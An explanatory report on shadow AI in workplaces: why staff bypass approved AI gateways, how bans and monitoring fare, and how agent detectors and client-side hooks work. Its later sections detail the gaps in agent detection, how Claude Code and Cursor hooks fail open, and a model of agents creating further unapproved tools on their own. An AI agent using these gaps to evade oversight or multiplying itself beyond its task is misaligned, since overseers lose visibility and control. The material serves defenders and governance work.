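These percentages measure how often researchers wrote about each cause, so a common cause can still have a low figure. In one of the reviewed studies, 80% of the employees who violated IT standards didn't know they were doing so, which suggests that ignorance matters more than the 8% figure implies. Few of the studies tested cause and effect. Of the 107 studies, 63 were qualitative, mostly interviews and case studies, and only five used experiments.

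Klotz and colleagues advise against banning shadow IT completely, because it can make people more productive and a ban could harm their motivation. They make an exception for critical processes and highly regulated businesses. But they cite a study that casts doubt on the usual alternative, improving the official system. In that study, people who used shadow systems found the official system just as useful as other people did. An employer could therefore improve its approved AI assistant and still find that staff use another one.

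### What happened to 27 hidden systems

Canale and Soulis also cite a study that traced what happened to 27 shadow systems after they were discovered. The researchers interviewed users, developers and IT managers at organisations with headquarters in Germany or Switzerland. Eleven of the systems were replaced, and four were closed without a replacement. The other 12 were kept, four under the control of the IT department and eight under the business units that had created them.

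Systems usually closed when they had technical and human problems at the same time. A recycling firm's truck-routing system, for example, ran on an outdated platform, and then the company developing it went bankrupt. Systems that worked well tended to survive, and where IT policies were strict, the IT department was more likely to take them over. Interviewees chose cases they considered critical or revealing, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. A department may also depend on a hidden database far more than an employee depends on one chatbot.

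Internal politics can also keep shadow systems going. *Shadow systems, risk, and shifting power relations in organizations* (Furstenau, Rothe and Sandner, 2017), a study of a savings bank, explains why the bank's shadow systems persisted partly by shifts in power between business units and the centre.

### The compliance budget

Most employees will put some effort into security, but only up to a point. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed how complying would burden and benefit them personally, and their compliance declined once the burden reached a threshold.

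Sasse adds in *Designing for the Human Element in Security* that the burden people perceive matters more than the measured burden, and that it accumulates over tasks. The burden includes mental effort, delays and having to restart interrupted work. Sasse's examples include a user who spends 30 minutes a day logging in and people who use a gadget to jiggle the mouse so that their screen never locks.

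If the effort of following security rules adds up, a developer might disconnect from an AI gateway partly because of passwords and other demands unrelated to AI. Unlike a screen lock, the gateway can also wrongly refuse requests. Suppose a developer at the imaginary firm of 1,000 people sends 200 requests a day and the gateway wrongly refuses 2% of them. If each of the four refusals takes five minutes to deal with, compliance takes 20 minutes a day. Changing the endpoint address might take one minute, and the change lasts until someone reverses it.

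Seventeen interviews can show how people reason about compliance, but not how large the compliance budget is or how much it varies between people. *Comply or die is dead*, which draws on interviews with 126 employees, supports the general explanation. It identifies a perceived conflict between security and productive work as a reason for breaking the rules.

### Shadow security

Some people who break a security rule still try to protect their employer. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed 118 interviews at a multinational company and called this behaviour "shadow security". All 118 employees understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took steps to protect it. But 53 said that security mechanisms had blocked their work, and 47 said that security had slowed it down.

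The workarounds followed from specific problems. Twelve people kept local copies of files because the secure connection to the company's network was unreliable. Thirteen described staff using colleagues' accounts because access took too long to arrange. One of those staff, a new team member, waited about four months. One employee copied files to an unencrypted memory stick and then deleted them, believing this was reasonably safe.

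That belief is the main danger of shadow security. Employees see only some of the risks and design their own protection around those. For example, a developer might move customer records to a local model so the provider can't read them, without considering that an agent could delete them.

Managers often helped to create these local practices. Fifty-seven employees said they interpreted security messages by talking to their manager or colleagues, but the three managers in the study had received no security training. Eight employees said the company had ignored security problems they reported. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that a lack of complaints doesn't show that security is working as intended.

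The interviewees had answered an invitation in a company newsletter, so they may have cared more about security than their colleagues. The numbers also come from one company, and they are less likely than the explanations to apply elsewhere.

### Shadow AI at Australian infrastructure operators

Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, looked for similar behaviour with AI. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), they interviewed 32 people from 27 operators of critical infrastructure between December 2025 and April 2026. Ten operators were in energy, ten in water and sewerage, and seven in communications. The interviewees were mostly executives, senior managers and heads of technology, so they described their staff's behaviour from a manager's viewpoint.

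Interviewees at 26 of the 27 organisations said shadow AI was common. One estimated that "close to 80 or 90% of people" used it. Staff mainly asked public chatbots to draft or summarise documents and to help with research. One interviewee admitted using shadow AI to prepare a technical report.

People worked around controls mainly to save time, and they already had public tools on their phones. Approved tools arrived slowly. Some operators planned in five-year cycles, and one interviewee said an operator could miss an opportunity if it hadn't anticipated the investment before a four-year regulatory cycle began. Old databases made outside tools more attractive, and some staff took executives' enthusiasm for AI as permission to experiment.

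Staff could also use AI in unapproved ways within approved software. Vendors switched on AI features before the organisation had assessed them, and employees tried them. Some administrators, who could install anything on their machines, deployed tools without seeking approval. An organisation might therefore depend on administrators both to maintain its safeguards and to follow them.

The organisations usually combined several responses.

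| Response | What organisations did | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Blocked all unapproved tools, or only selected ones | Staff can use their own devices |
| Monitoring | Recorded visits to AI services and uploads | Data may have left before anyone responds |
| Warnings and nudges | Showed a message about sensitive data | Users can ignore it |
| Exceptions | Let people formally accept a risk | People have to ask |
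| Approved alternatives | Provided a company tool, most often Microsoft Copilot | Some staff still preferred public tools |
| Training | Taught staff about sensitive data and accountability | Courses rarely covered shadow AI itself |

Many interviewees preferred monitoring to blocking because it gave them a reason to talk with staff and showed them what staff wanted, which they could use to choose an approved tool. They also worried that strict blocks would stifle innovation, damage trust or push people onto personal devices.

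Another reason was that they had seen little serious harm. Staff had uploaded engineering drawings, internal surveys and code containing personal information, but interviewees reported no catastrophic consequences. At one organisation, software that looks for sensitive data leaving the company raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues warn that repeated minor breaches can start to seem normal when nothing terrible follows. An organisation that monitors AI use but rarely acts on what it finds may be getting used to the risk.

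### The organisation that blocked early

The one organisation that reported no shadow AI had blocked unapproved tools early in ChatGPT's rise. This may have worked because an early block could stop people from forming the habit of using them at work. At another organisation, staff were already using ChatGPT when the policy arrived, and the interviewee there blamed "inertia" for their continued use. Other organisations blocked tools later or blocked only some of them, and still reported shadow AI.

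However, the early blocker could report only the AI use it could see. Once a website is blocked on work laptops, monitoring records no visits to it, whether staff have stopped using AI or switched to their phones. Staff probably did want to use AI, because the same interviewee mentioned databases dating from the 1980s. An anonymous staff survey that asked about personal devices would be better evidence than the interviewee's report, although some people might still hide their use.

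All the organisations followed government advice to block the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and the researchers don't name it among the unapproved tools. This may suggest that blocking helps, but staff could easily turn to another chatbot, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if an employer blocked them all.

### Why nobody reported shadow agents

None of the interviewees knew of any shadow agents. One said staff used "just chat", and another had seen no use of CrewAI or similar platforms for building agents. This seems to conflict with Snyk's scan, which found tool servers for agents on about half of developers' machines.

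Both results could be accurate, because developers are much more likely to use agents than most employees of a water company, and Snyk's count may include approved tools.

But the interviewees may have missed some agents, because they seem to have been thinking of agents that somebody builds, whereas a coding agent comes ready-made in an editor or a terminal. The same interviews mention staff who used Claude for coding and developers who installed tools or started models before asking for approval. At one organisation, staff built their own systems for answering questions from documents, and managers found out only when the builders wanted to share them.

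These examples show that technical staff could set up AI software without their leaders' knowledge, though none proves that an agent was running. The leaders' reports are therefore weak evidence that shadow agents were absent. The study's evidence on controls comes almost entirely from experience with chatbots.

### Do bans only move use out of sight?

Several of the Australian interviewees expected a ban to move AI use to personal devices, where, as one put it, "we can't see it at all". Bello and Hastings (2026) write in *Governing Bring Your Own AI* that prohibition without training and an approved alternative "merely converts visible use into concealed use".

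The word "merely" implies that nobody stops. Some people probably would, because a phone is less convenient or because they don't want to break a clear rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 people at the example firm use unapproved AI on their work laptops. After the firm blocks it, 120 stop and 80 switch to their phones. The firm would see no unapproved use in its records, but the number of people using unapproved AI would have fallen by 60%.

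A block reduces total harm if:

**share of use that moves × harm per moved use, relative to before < 1**

If 40% of use moves elsewhere, the block still reduces harm overall unless each of those uses becomes more than 2.5 times as harmful. They could become more harmful because the firm can no longer warn the user or find out which data left. The calculation also leaves out the lost benefits of useful tools.

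If people switch from an agent on a work laptop to a chatbot on a phone, much of the danger may disappear, although they can still photograph a screen and send the chatbot the picture. A home computer is more worrying because a developer can copy the firm's code to it and run an agent there, outside every safeguard on the firm's machines.

To measure these effects, researchers would need to record AI use before and after a block, on both personal and work devices. Ideally, they would also compare the results with similar organisations that had blocked nothing. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed people at each organisation only once, so their evidence on displacement is the judgement of experienced managers rather than measurements. KPMG's higher figure for rule-breaking under bans can't establish these effects either, because any use counts as rule-breaking under a ban.

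Kirlappos and colleagues criticize rigid security, but they accept that "hard" technical controls may prevent workarounds from developing. They worry that such controls alienate employees and make them more resistant to other rules.

### A model in which prohibition fails

Canale and Soulis cite Bello and Hastings for the finding that prohibition leaves risk close to its starting level. The finding comes from a model and follows from the model's definition of prohibition as a written ban with no technical controls.

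Bello and Hastings count seven families of technical control, including software that inspects outgoing data and web gateways that restrict particular sites. They then estimate how much of the usual guidance on AI risk an organisation can't enforce when employees use their own accounts. With no controls, this gap is 0.77, partly because they assume that only a quarter of the guidance's normal coverage still applies to personal accounts. The gap then shrinks as the organisation adds controls:

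**gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × number of control families / 7)**

| Level | Control families | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | 0 | 0.77 |
| Awareness | 1 | 0.67 |
| Guardrails | 3 | 0.47 |
| Integrated | 6 | 0.18 |
| Optimised | 7 | 0.08 |

A written ban scores 0.77 because it has no control families. If the example firm enforced its ban with a web gateway that blocked AI sites, the formula would give 0.67, regardless of how many employees the block stopped. Bello and Hastings acknowledge that varying the assumptions within the ranges they tested changes the scores but can't change their order.

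The paper explains the result by saying that a ban doesn't address people's motives for using AI. That may be true, but the model includes only technical controls, not motives, and the paper describes it as directional rather than empirical. The model offers a reasonable argument against relying on a policy document, but it doesn't test whether blocking works.

The real cases don't test whether bans fail either. Samsung allowed staff to use ChatGPT in 2023, and within about 20 days three engineers had submitted confidential material, including source code. The company banned ChatGPT only after those leaks.

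In 2026, an employee of a community bank used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank responded by blocking unapproved AI sites and tightening access to its data. A block on the bank's network might not have stopped someone using a personal device, but tighter access could have kept the records off that device.

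### Approved alternatives

Many of the Australian organisations tried to replace shadow AI with an approved tool, and some blocked public tools only after the replacement was available. In terms of the compliance budget, the approved tool reduces the effort of following the rules, and the block then increases the effort of breaking them. Blocking first leaves staff with extra effort and no easy way to avoid it.

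Interviewees thought approved tools reduced shadow AI but didn't eliminate it, particularly where the tools lacked a feature or some staff couldn't get access. Sometimes the approved tool already had the feature staff wanted. At one organisation, managers told staff who preferred ChatGPT or Claude that they could turn on some of those models within Copilot.

An approved alternative works best if people don't have to do anything to comply. In the shadow security study, 19 employees said they behaved securely because security was part of another process or took almost no effort. One worked in a building that was introducing shared desks, so nobody could leave papers out overnight. The example firm could get a similar effect by delivering every laptop with a good coding agent already connected to the gateway.

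Approving a tool doesn't remove every risk. One Australian interviewee worried that AI analysis in an approved system could reveal a colleague's pay without breaking any access rule. A firm that moves its staff to an approved tool still has to check what that tool can access.

### Fines for unrecorded messages

US financial regulators have dealt with a similar problem for years. Brokers and investment advisers must keep records of certain business communications, but their employees can easily text a client or use WhatsApp on a personal phone. Employees who do this avoid the recorded channel without attacking it, as does an employee whose AI client bypasses a gateway.

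The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has pursued firms over these "off-channel" messages since late 2021. In 2022, sixteen firms agreed to pay more than $1.1 billion in settlements (*Wall Street Firms Settle with SEC over Electronic Record-Keeping Failures*, The Trusted Professional). *SEC Denies Motions Challenging Settlement Terms for Off-Channel Communications* (2025), by the law firm Simpson Thacher, put the total at nearly $3 billion from more than 50 firms by July 2025.

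The SEC probably charged well over 50 firms over off-channel communications. It had charged 40 by October 2023, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Continues Focus on Off-Channel Communications* (2024). It charged 26 more in August 2024 and 12 in a later wave, for a total of 78 if no firm is counted twice.

These cases are good evidence that an internal rule can fail on a large scale. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the SEC found "pervasive and longstanding" use of unapproved channels, and that firms admitted employees had used them to discuss investment recommendations and advice. But the SEC charged only firms where it had found violations, so the cases don't show how often such rules succeed.

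A firm could have stopped using off-channel messages as soon as it heard about the first fines and still have had to pay for earlier messages, so the repeated waves of penalties don't show that fines had no effect. In a 2023 case against 11 firms, the SEC found off-channel messages from at least 2019, as reported in PLANADVISER's *SEC Charges Wells, BNP, Others With Electronic Communications Misuse*. The first fines in the campaign came after that.

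The penalties changed what firms had to do. The 16 firms in the 2022 settlements began improving their compliance policies, and The 40 Act Blog reports that the 26 firms in the August 2024 wave agreed to hire independent compliance consultants. In 2025, the SEC refused requests from 16 firms to modify their settlement terms.

The SEC also gave firms a reason to disclose violations. Three of the 26 firms reported themselves and paid $5.5 million, $4.5 million and $1.6 million. The other 23 paid an average of about $16.6 million, although they may have been larger or committed more serious violations. An employer could likewise treat staff more leniently if they report an unconnected AI tool before anyone finds it.

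The penalties and new policies don't show how much employees' messaging changed. To find out whether staff returned to recorded channels, a firm would have to compare their use of personal phones for business before and after the new rules. The pressure on firms may also be easing. In *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions*, the law firm White & Case expects the SEC to add off-channel messaging violations to broader cases instead of pursuing them separately.

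An employer or regulator would probably find unrecorded AI use harder to prove than unrecorded text messages. A text message has a recipient, who may keep a copy and hand it to an investigator, but an employee who uses a model running on their own laptop can delete the only copy of the conversation.

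## Can an organisation see AI use that avoids its gateway?

An organisation can see some of the AI use that avoids its gateway. On computers it manages, it can usually find well-known AI products and sometimes home-made agents. It will miss many agents that run briefly, reach a model through an unfamiliar service or run on someone's own device. Detecting a tool is also easier than telling whether its requests go through the gateway.

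Canale and Soulis compared the main detection methods with their own program, Agent Detector, which scans Windows laptops for AI agents. The table gives their ratings, which are based on how each method works rather than on test results.

| Method | Known products | Home-made agents | Local models | Laptops off the office network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network logs | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
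| Encrypted-traffic analysis | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Software inventory | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Vendor agent discovery | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Continuous device telemetry | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Agent Detector | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |

### What the network reveals

Many companies log which internet services their computers contact. Microsoft's *Find your cloud app and calculate risk scores* describes software that compares these logs with a catalogue of more than 31,000 cloud apps, including model providers and MCP servers. By default, the software can't discover apps that aren't in the catalogue, so it would probably miss a little-known relay. Administrators can add their own entries to the catalogue.

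At the imaginary firm of 1,000 people, the log could show that a developer had removed the gateway's address from Claude Code, because the laptop would start sending requests straight to Anthropic. But a correctly connected client also contacts Anthropic directly for a few routine checks, so the firm would have to look at how much data each laptop sends to Anthropic, not just whether it sends any.

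The log also identifies the computer but not the program, so an approved application and an unapproved script that call the same provider look alike. Laptops at home appear in the log only if they send their traffic through a company proxy. A newer standard, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the server's name when a connection opens, though name lookups and server addresses may still reveal it.

Encrypted-traffic analysis can be used to infer more about traffic from the size, direction and timing of its data packets, without decrypting them. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten language models. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy (the average success rate across the ten) and the type of prompt, out of six, with 76.7% accuracy. However, the researchers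 ran downloaded models themselves, and the classifier could only choose among the models it was trained on, so it could not report that traffic came from another model or from no model at all.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded 3,114 agent runs, some of them harmless tasks and some cyberattacks in isolated environments. They then tested whether 13 existing methods of traffic analysis could infer what the agents were doing. All 13 classified more than 90% of the test runs correctly as harmless or malicious, but 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless, so a program that called every run harmless would also have scored 90.4%. Seven of the methods caught fewer than half of the 20 malicious runs. When the methods had to tell five kinds of activity apart, the best accuracy was 72.7%.

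The firm first needs to know whether a connection involves AI, and neither study tested this. Li and colleagues recorded only traffic from agents, and Pouryousef and colleagues recorded only traffic from language models. If traffic analysis could distinguish AI connections from others, it might find relays that no catalogue lists, because a relay that streams a model's answer would probably preserve some of its timing. For now, it would give the firm only a probability that a connection involves AI, and would not identify the program or the user.

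### Inventories and agent discovery

A software inventory lists the programs installed on each computer. Commvault's *Viewing Detected AI Agents on Laptops* describes one that checks every 12 hours for ChatGPT Desktop, Claude Cowork and OpenClaw. An inventory can't list a script that has no installer, and it doesn't show whether anyone uses an installed program.

Security vendors have started to look for agents specifically. Microsoft lists 23 agents that its Defender for Endpoint security software can discover, including coding agents, desktop apps and editor extensions. Shteinberg (2026), in *The next frontier in endpoint security*, announced the feature for Windows and macOS, but Microsoft's documentation mentions only Windows. *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* (Miller, 2026) says the feature was still in preview in June 2026 and would require a Plan 2 licence.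 It works only on devices an organisation has enrolled, so it can't find an agent on an employee's home computer.

For each agent, Microsoft Defender shows details such as the user, the device, the connected tool servers and whether the agent approves its own actions. That last detail could help the firm find developers who have turned off approval prompts. But the published list doesn't include the endpoint address, so a copy of Claude Code that bypasses the gateway may look the same as one that uses it. Defender also creates only one entry for each combination of user, device and type of agent. If a developer ran Claude Code through the gateway in one terminal window and directly in another, both sessions would share an entry.

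### Continuous telemetry

Some monitoring software records events on a device as they happen, such as a program starting, a connection opening or the device looking up a server's name. Canale and Soulis suggest a rule that raises an alert when a program looks up a model provider's server name and then starts a command shell. They didn't test the rule, but it should catch agents that start and finish between two periodic scans.

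Periodic checks can miss very short tasks. *Agent-Warden* (2026) describes scripts that finish within milliseconds, before the next check. If the process that launched the script has also ended, an investigator may be unable to trace the script back to the agent. Agent-Warden records processes and files from within the operating system's kernel to preserve that link. *AgentSight* (2025) also works in the kernel and connects an agent's exchanges with a model to their effects on the computer.

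An organisation may already have some of the records it needs to detect AI use outside its gateway. Help Net Security's *OpenClaw Scanner* describes a free tool that searches existing endpoint-security logs for OpenClaw, without running anything new on employees' machines. The drawback of continuous telemetry is the volume of data, much of it about work unrelated to AI.

### Why behaviour alone can't identify an agent

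Since home-made agents have no product name, it is tempting to look for what they do. An agent keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands, but so do many ordinary developer tools. Canale and Soulis turn this into a general argument. They divide everything observable about a running program into two parts:

- Behaviour (β) covers the processes it starts, the files it touches, and the number, timing and volume of its connections.
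- Identity (ι) covers names, such as those of the product, its publisher and the remote service.

Two programs are behavioural twins if they have the same behaviour but different identities. Suppose an agent contacts a model provider every few seconds and runs commands. If its author replaces the provider with a public index of software packages and changes nothing else, the result is an ordinary automation script with the same behaviour. For any detector f that uses only behaviour:

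**if β(agent) = β(twin), then f(agent) = f(twin)**

The detector must flag both programs or neither, so it either raises a false alarm or misses the agent.

The argument is valid, but its importance depends on how often real programs are exact twins. Canale and Soulis accept that real agents may differ from other automation in ways that a better behavioural detector could use. For example, models stream their answers in a recognisable pattern, and an agent often runs a command just after an answer ends.

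*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), a study of web browsing, suggests that such signs of "thinking" may be less useful than they seem. Two measurements of mouse activity were enough to detect every agent in its tests. Removing all four measurements meant to capture an agent's pattern of pausing, thinking and acting did not make detection worse. The signal came from the software that controlled the browser, so an ordinary script using the same software would presumably look much like an agent.

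Identity isn't enough by itself either, because a connection to a model provider could come from a simple chat program that can't act on the computer. Agent Detector therefore looks for a process that is connected to a known model service and has also started a shell or a similar program. It scans once an hour, using information that Windows already keeps and a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for AI services. It doesn't read prompts or file contents.

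### Testing Agent Detector

Canale and Soulis tested the detector on one workstation with 24 small set-ups, each of which they ran five times:

- Twelve were synthetic agents, most of which contacted a real AI service and ran harmless commands.
- Three were AI components that aren't agents by themselves, such as a tool server with no model attached.
- Nine were benign workloads: three behavioural twins, five ordinary developer tasks, and a script that had inherited an endpoint address setting without using AI.

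The study compared Agent Detector with three simpler detectors. The first looked only for the file names of known products. The second flagged any interpreter, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. The third applied the same rule to every program. The table counts a set-up as flagged if the detector flagged it in most of the five runs.

| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Benign workloads flagged, of 9 | AI components found, of 3 |
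|---|---|---|---|
| Product names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour of interpreters | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins, as expected from the argument, but they also flagged an ordinary installation of a JavaScript package. On the same workstation, the broader rule flagged the VS Code editor and the program that runs the Windows desktop. The product-name detector could not find the synthetic agents because they had no product names.

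Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its reliability. It found two of the twelve agents in only three of the five runs, and when the researchers repeated the tests with administrator rights, it missed one of those two every time. They had also corrected the detector after seeing earlier results on five of the 21 agents and benign workloads. A perfect result on only twelve agents is statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%.

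One of those corrections matters for any organisation with a gateway. An early version of the detector treated any process with an endpoint address setting as connected to a model. Developers who set that address for their whole user account to reach a company gateway would have triggered false alarms, because the detector would have classified their ordinary scripts as agents.

The synthetic agents in the tests also used invalid keys, so the services rejected their requests and no model streamed an answer. Streaming might have helped a behavioural detector. The results are therefore good evidence against the two simple rules, but they provide little evidence about a detector that looks for streaming.

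### What the detector misses

The main weakness of scanning is that it can miss an agent that connects only from time to time. Canale and Soulis scanned a computer at 40 random moments while running such an agent on it, and Agent Detector found the agent in 15 scans, or 38%. If every hourly scan had the same chance of finding such an agent while it was working, five scans would find it at least once about 90% of the time. That may be good enough for an inventory the firm builds over a week, but not for catching a particular upload.

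Detection also depends on the provider. Anthropic publishes addresses that it uses only for its own service, so Agent Detector can recognise a connection to them at any time. Many other providers share addresses with unrelated websites. For these, Agent Detector relies on Windows' temporary record of name lookups, which lasted no more than five minutes in the tests, so an hourly scan will usually miss an agent that keeps a single connection open to such a provider.

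Other gaps remain however often the scan runs:

- The detector can't recognise a relay that is missing from its catalogue and that no setting on the laptop reveals.
- It can't see processes inside a virtual machine.
- Agents in a provider's cloud or on a personal device leave nothing for it to find on the work laptop.
- It deliberately ignores connections from browsers, so web chatbots are left to network controls.

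Scanning a laptop can find some local runtimes, but it can miss agents that finish between scans. Of the gaps in what an organisation can see, this is the one that continuous telemetry is most likely to close.

Agent Detector also looks for unapproved tools rather than tools that bypass the gateway. It treats a finding as approved if either the tool or the service is on the organisation's approved list. If the example firm approved Claude Code, a copy that sent requests straight to Anthropic would count as approved. The direct connection would still appear in the evidence, but someone at the firm would have to look for it.

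### Can unapproved tools multiply by themselves?

Canale and Soulis argue that detection is becoming more urgent because agents can create further unapproved tools, such as scripts, automations and tool servers. Some of those can create more tools without a person's involvement. Their model tracks the number of tools from month to month:

**next month's tools = this month's tools × (1 − removal rate + self-creation rate) + new tools made by users**

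The removal rate is the share of tools that disappear each month, either because the organisation removes them or because people abandon them. The self-creation rate is the average number of new tools that each existing tool creates in a month. If self-creation exceeds removal, the total grows exponentially. If removal is higher, the total settles at:

**tools per employee = new tools per user per month / (removal rate − self-creation rate)**

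This version of the formula assumes that every employee eventually uses an unapproved agent. With 0.5 new tools per user per month, self-creation of 0.10 and removal of 0.15, the total settles at 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 tools per employee, or 10,000 at the example firm. With removal at 0.05, the number of existing tools grows by 5% a month even if users add none. The next table starts from zero tools and assumes for simplicity that everyone uses an unapproved agent from the first month.

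| Time | Tools per employee, removal 0.15 | Tools per employee, removal 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| 2 years | 7.1 | 22 |
| 5 years | 9.5 | 177 |

Canale and Soulis say these numbers are illustrative. They know of no measurement of how quickly agent-made tools create others, and they don't claim that any organisation has passed the threshold. The model also leaves out limits on growth, such as computing budgets or a shortage of useful tasks.

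The assumptions about use and removal may be too pessimistic. If only 40% of employees used unapproved agents, which is within the range surveys suggest for unapproved AI of all kinds, the stable total would be four tools per employee instead of ten. A removal rate of 0.05 also implies that the average tool stays in use for 20 months. Many small scripts probably last a few days, which would push the removal rate well above 0.15 even if nobody detected any tools. The model is less convincing as a forecast than as a reason to look for automations that keep running, especially those that can create others.

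### Telling staff what the detector found

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved tool, it shows the user a notice with the name of the tool, the company's AI policy and a contact address. The user has to tick a box to close it. Canale and Soulis contrast this with Microsoft's approach, quoting its deployment guidance that users "are not notified or affected" by its scans.

Notifying people makes sense because many who break AI rules don't know them, and a list that only the security team sees doesn't tell them the rules. But the researchers didn't test whether the notice changes what people do. The record that a user acknowledged the notice is also weak evidence, because another program running under the user's account could create it.

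The notice reappears after every scan while the tool remains, which could mean eight interruptions in a working day. If employees have a limited compliance budget, repeated notices will use up some of it. One notice per tool, repeated only when the policy changes, might work better.

An employer can run silent discovery openly by telling all staff in advance what it monitors and why, then scanning without showing a notice each time. Canale and Soulis recommend a silent trial so that an organisation can find false alarms before it interrupts anyone.

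### Privacy and employment law

Detection methods differ in how much they reveal about employees. Traffic analysis can expose both which service someone uses and what they ask about. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) treats identifying agents from encrypted traffic as a threat to users' privacy. Shteinberg promotes the ability to search agent records alongside email, identity and network data, which helps investigators but also gives the employer a detailed view of a person's day.

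Even a simple scan, repeated over time, can show roughly when someone works with an agent. If Agent Detector records every hour whether a tool is active, it produces about 40 observations per employee in a working week. But these records can mislead. In one scan, the detector reported two background services as active, although they run whether or not anyone is using the app. A manager who treated "active" as proof of use could wrongly accuse someone.

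Canale and Soulis discuss the law in the European Union and France, which they consider among the strictest jurisdictions. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a legal basis for monitoring, must collect no more data than necessary and inform employees. The basis would usually be the employer's legitimate interest in securing its systems, but public authorities can't rely on this basis when performing their tasks. Consent is rarely suitable because employees often can't refuse freely, so ticking the box on a notice shows at most that the employee received the information. The GDPR also requires an impact assessment where monitoring is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. Canale and Soulis advise employers to assume that an hourly scan of every laptop needs one.

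French law adds several conditions. An employer can't collect personal information about employees with a device it hasn't told them about beforehand. A company with at least 50 employees must inform and consult its works council, the body that represents staff, before it introduces a way to monitor their activity. Any restriction of employees' rights must be proportionate to its purpose, and the French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive. This is how two people who designed a monitoring tool interpret the law, and other countries' rules differ.

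If the example firm were in France, it would therefore have to consult its works council before even a silent trial. It could reduce the intrusion by keeping only the dates when it first and last saw each tool, instead of every hourly result. Removing user names from the report wouldn't make it anonymous, because most work laptops have only one user.

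## How far do controls on the user's own machine hold?

A control on a laptop can hold against the laptop's user if the user has no administrator rights and the control covers every AI client the user can start. Few of AI vendors' controls meet both conditions. Most apply to only one product, and some let an action go ahead when the check breaks.

| Control | Who can change it | AI clients it covers | What it can inspect |
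|---|---|---|---|
| User's own settings | The user | One product | Tool names, file paths and the text of commands |
| Hook in the user's settings | The user | One product | The name and arguments of each tool call |
| Managed settings, including managed hooks | Administrators | One product | Tool names, arguments, file paths and the text of commands |
| Software allowlist | Administrators | Every program on the machine | Which program is about to start |
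| Operating-system enforcement | Administrators, if they set it up | Whatever runs inside it | Files, programs and connections, but little of their purpose |

### Settings that the user can edit

Permission rules in a user's own settings file can stop a model from making mistakes, but the user can relax them at any time. A system-wide file is harder to change by accident. Google's *Gemini CLI for the enterprise* describes a system-wide file that overrides the user's own settings for Google's command-line agent. Google acknowledges that a user may still be able to point the agent at a different file. It suggests a small wrapper script that starts the agent with the company's file, and says the company's settings then load however the user runs the command.

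That claim seems too strong, because a wrapper affects only the launches that go through it. Google is more careful in a copy of the guide hosted by Mintlify, where it warns that these measures are not "a foolproof security boundary" and are meant to prevent accidental misuse. The measures are still useful if most people who bypass a safeguard do so by accident.

### Hooks that fail open

In Claude Code, a hook that runs before a tool call receives the tool's name and input, such as the text of a shell command, and can block the call. According to Anthropic's documentation, hooks work in the terminal, code editors, the desktop app and cloud sessions, and also cover helper agents. Hooks can therefore cover Claude Code thoroughly, but they have no effect in another vendor's client.

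Users can delete their own hooks or turn them all off with one setting. They can't use that setting to turn off hooks that an administrator delivers through managed settings, and the administrator can also block every other hook.

Even a managed hook may not block an action if the hook breaks. When a program finishes, it returns a number called an exit code, and a Claude Code hook blocks an action by returning 2. With most other errors, including exit code 1, the action goes ahead by default. Programs conventionally return 1 when they fail, so a policy script that crashes will often let the action through. The action also goes ahead if an administrator mistypes the script's location or the script takes too long to answer. Anthropic tells administrators not to rely on a stalled hook to block actions. Since version 2.1.295, administrators have been able to set a hook to block the action whenever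 the hook fails.

Whether a failed hook blocks an action by default can depend on unrelated software. On a Windows laptop without Git Bash, a command shell that comes with Git for Windows, some hooks block the action when they fail. If the developer then installs Git for Windows, the same failures let the action through.

Cursor also describes its hooks as "fail-open by default". In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reported that Cursor ran a command after a hook meant to refuse it returned a badly formatted answer. Someone who replied, apparently from Cursor's staff, agreed that this was "the wrong default" for security hooks.

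Vendors have a reason to let actions proceed when a hook fails. Many hooks only tidy up code or send a notification, and their failure shouldn't stop a developer's work. The choice is harder for a hook that enforces a policy. Suppose the connected clients at the imaginary firm of 1,000 people make 50,000 tool calls a week, and the hook times out on one in every 1,000. Each week, 50 calls would go unchecked if the hook fails open, or up to 50 would be wrongly refused if it fails closed. A mistake in typing the hook's location would affect all 50,000 calls.

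### Why a control can be present and still not decide

A hook can also run without requesting a decision. Animesh Shaw found an example in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, which tests whether a policy has the same effect wherever a system checks an action. Shaw's system, Oathpost, can check actions through a wrapper inside the agent's program, a hook, a gateway in front of tool servers, or a proxy on the agent's web traffic. All four use the same decision point. Shaw replayed 1,540 synthetic cases and compared the results with those from the wrapper.

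| Check | Cases compared with the wrapper | Cases it couldn't carry | Of those, limits of the check itself | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | – | 0 | – | 39.5 ms |
| Hook | 347 | 1,188 | 331 | 43.9 ms |
| Web proxy | 1,173 | 367 | 367 | 54.7 ms |
| Tool gateway | 345 | 1,195 | 317 | 91.8 ms |

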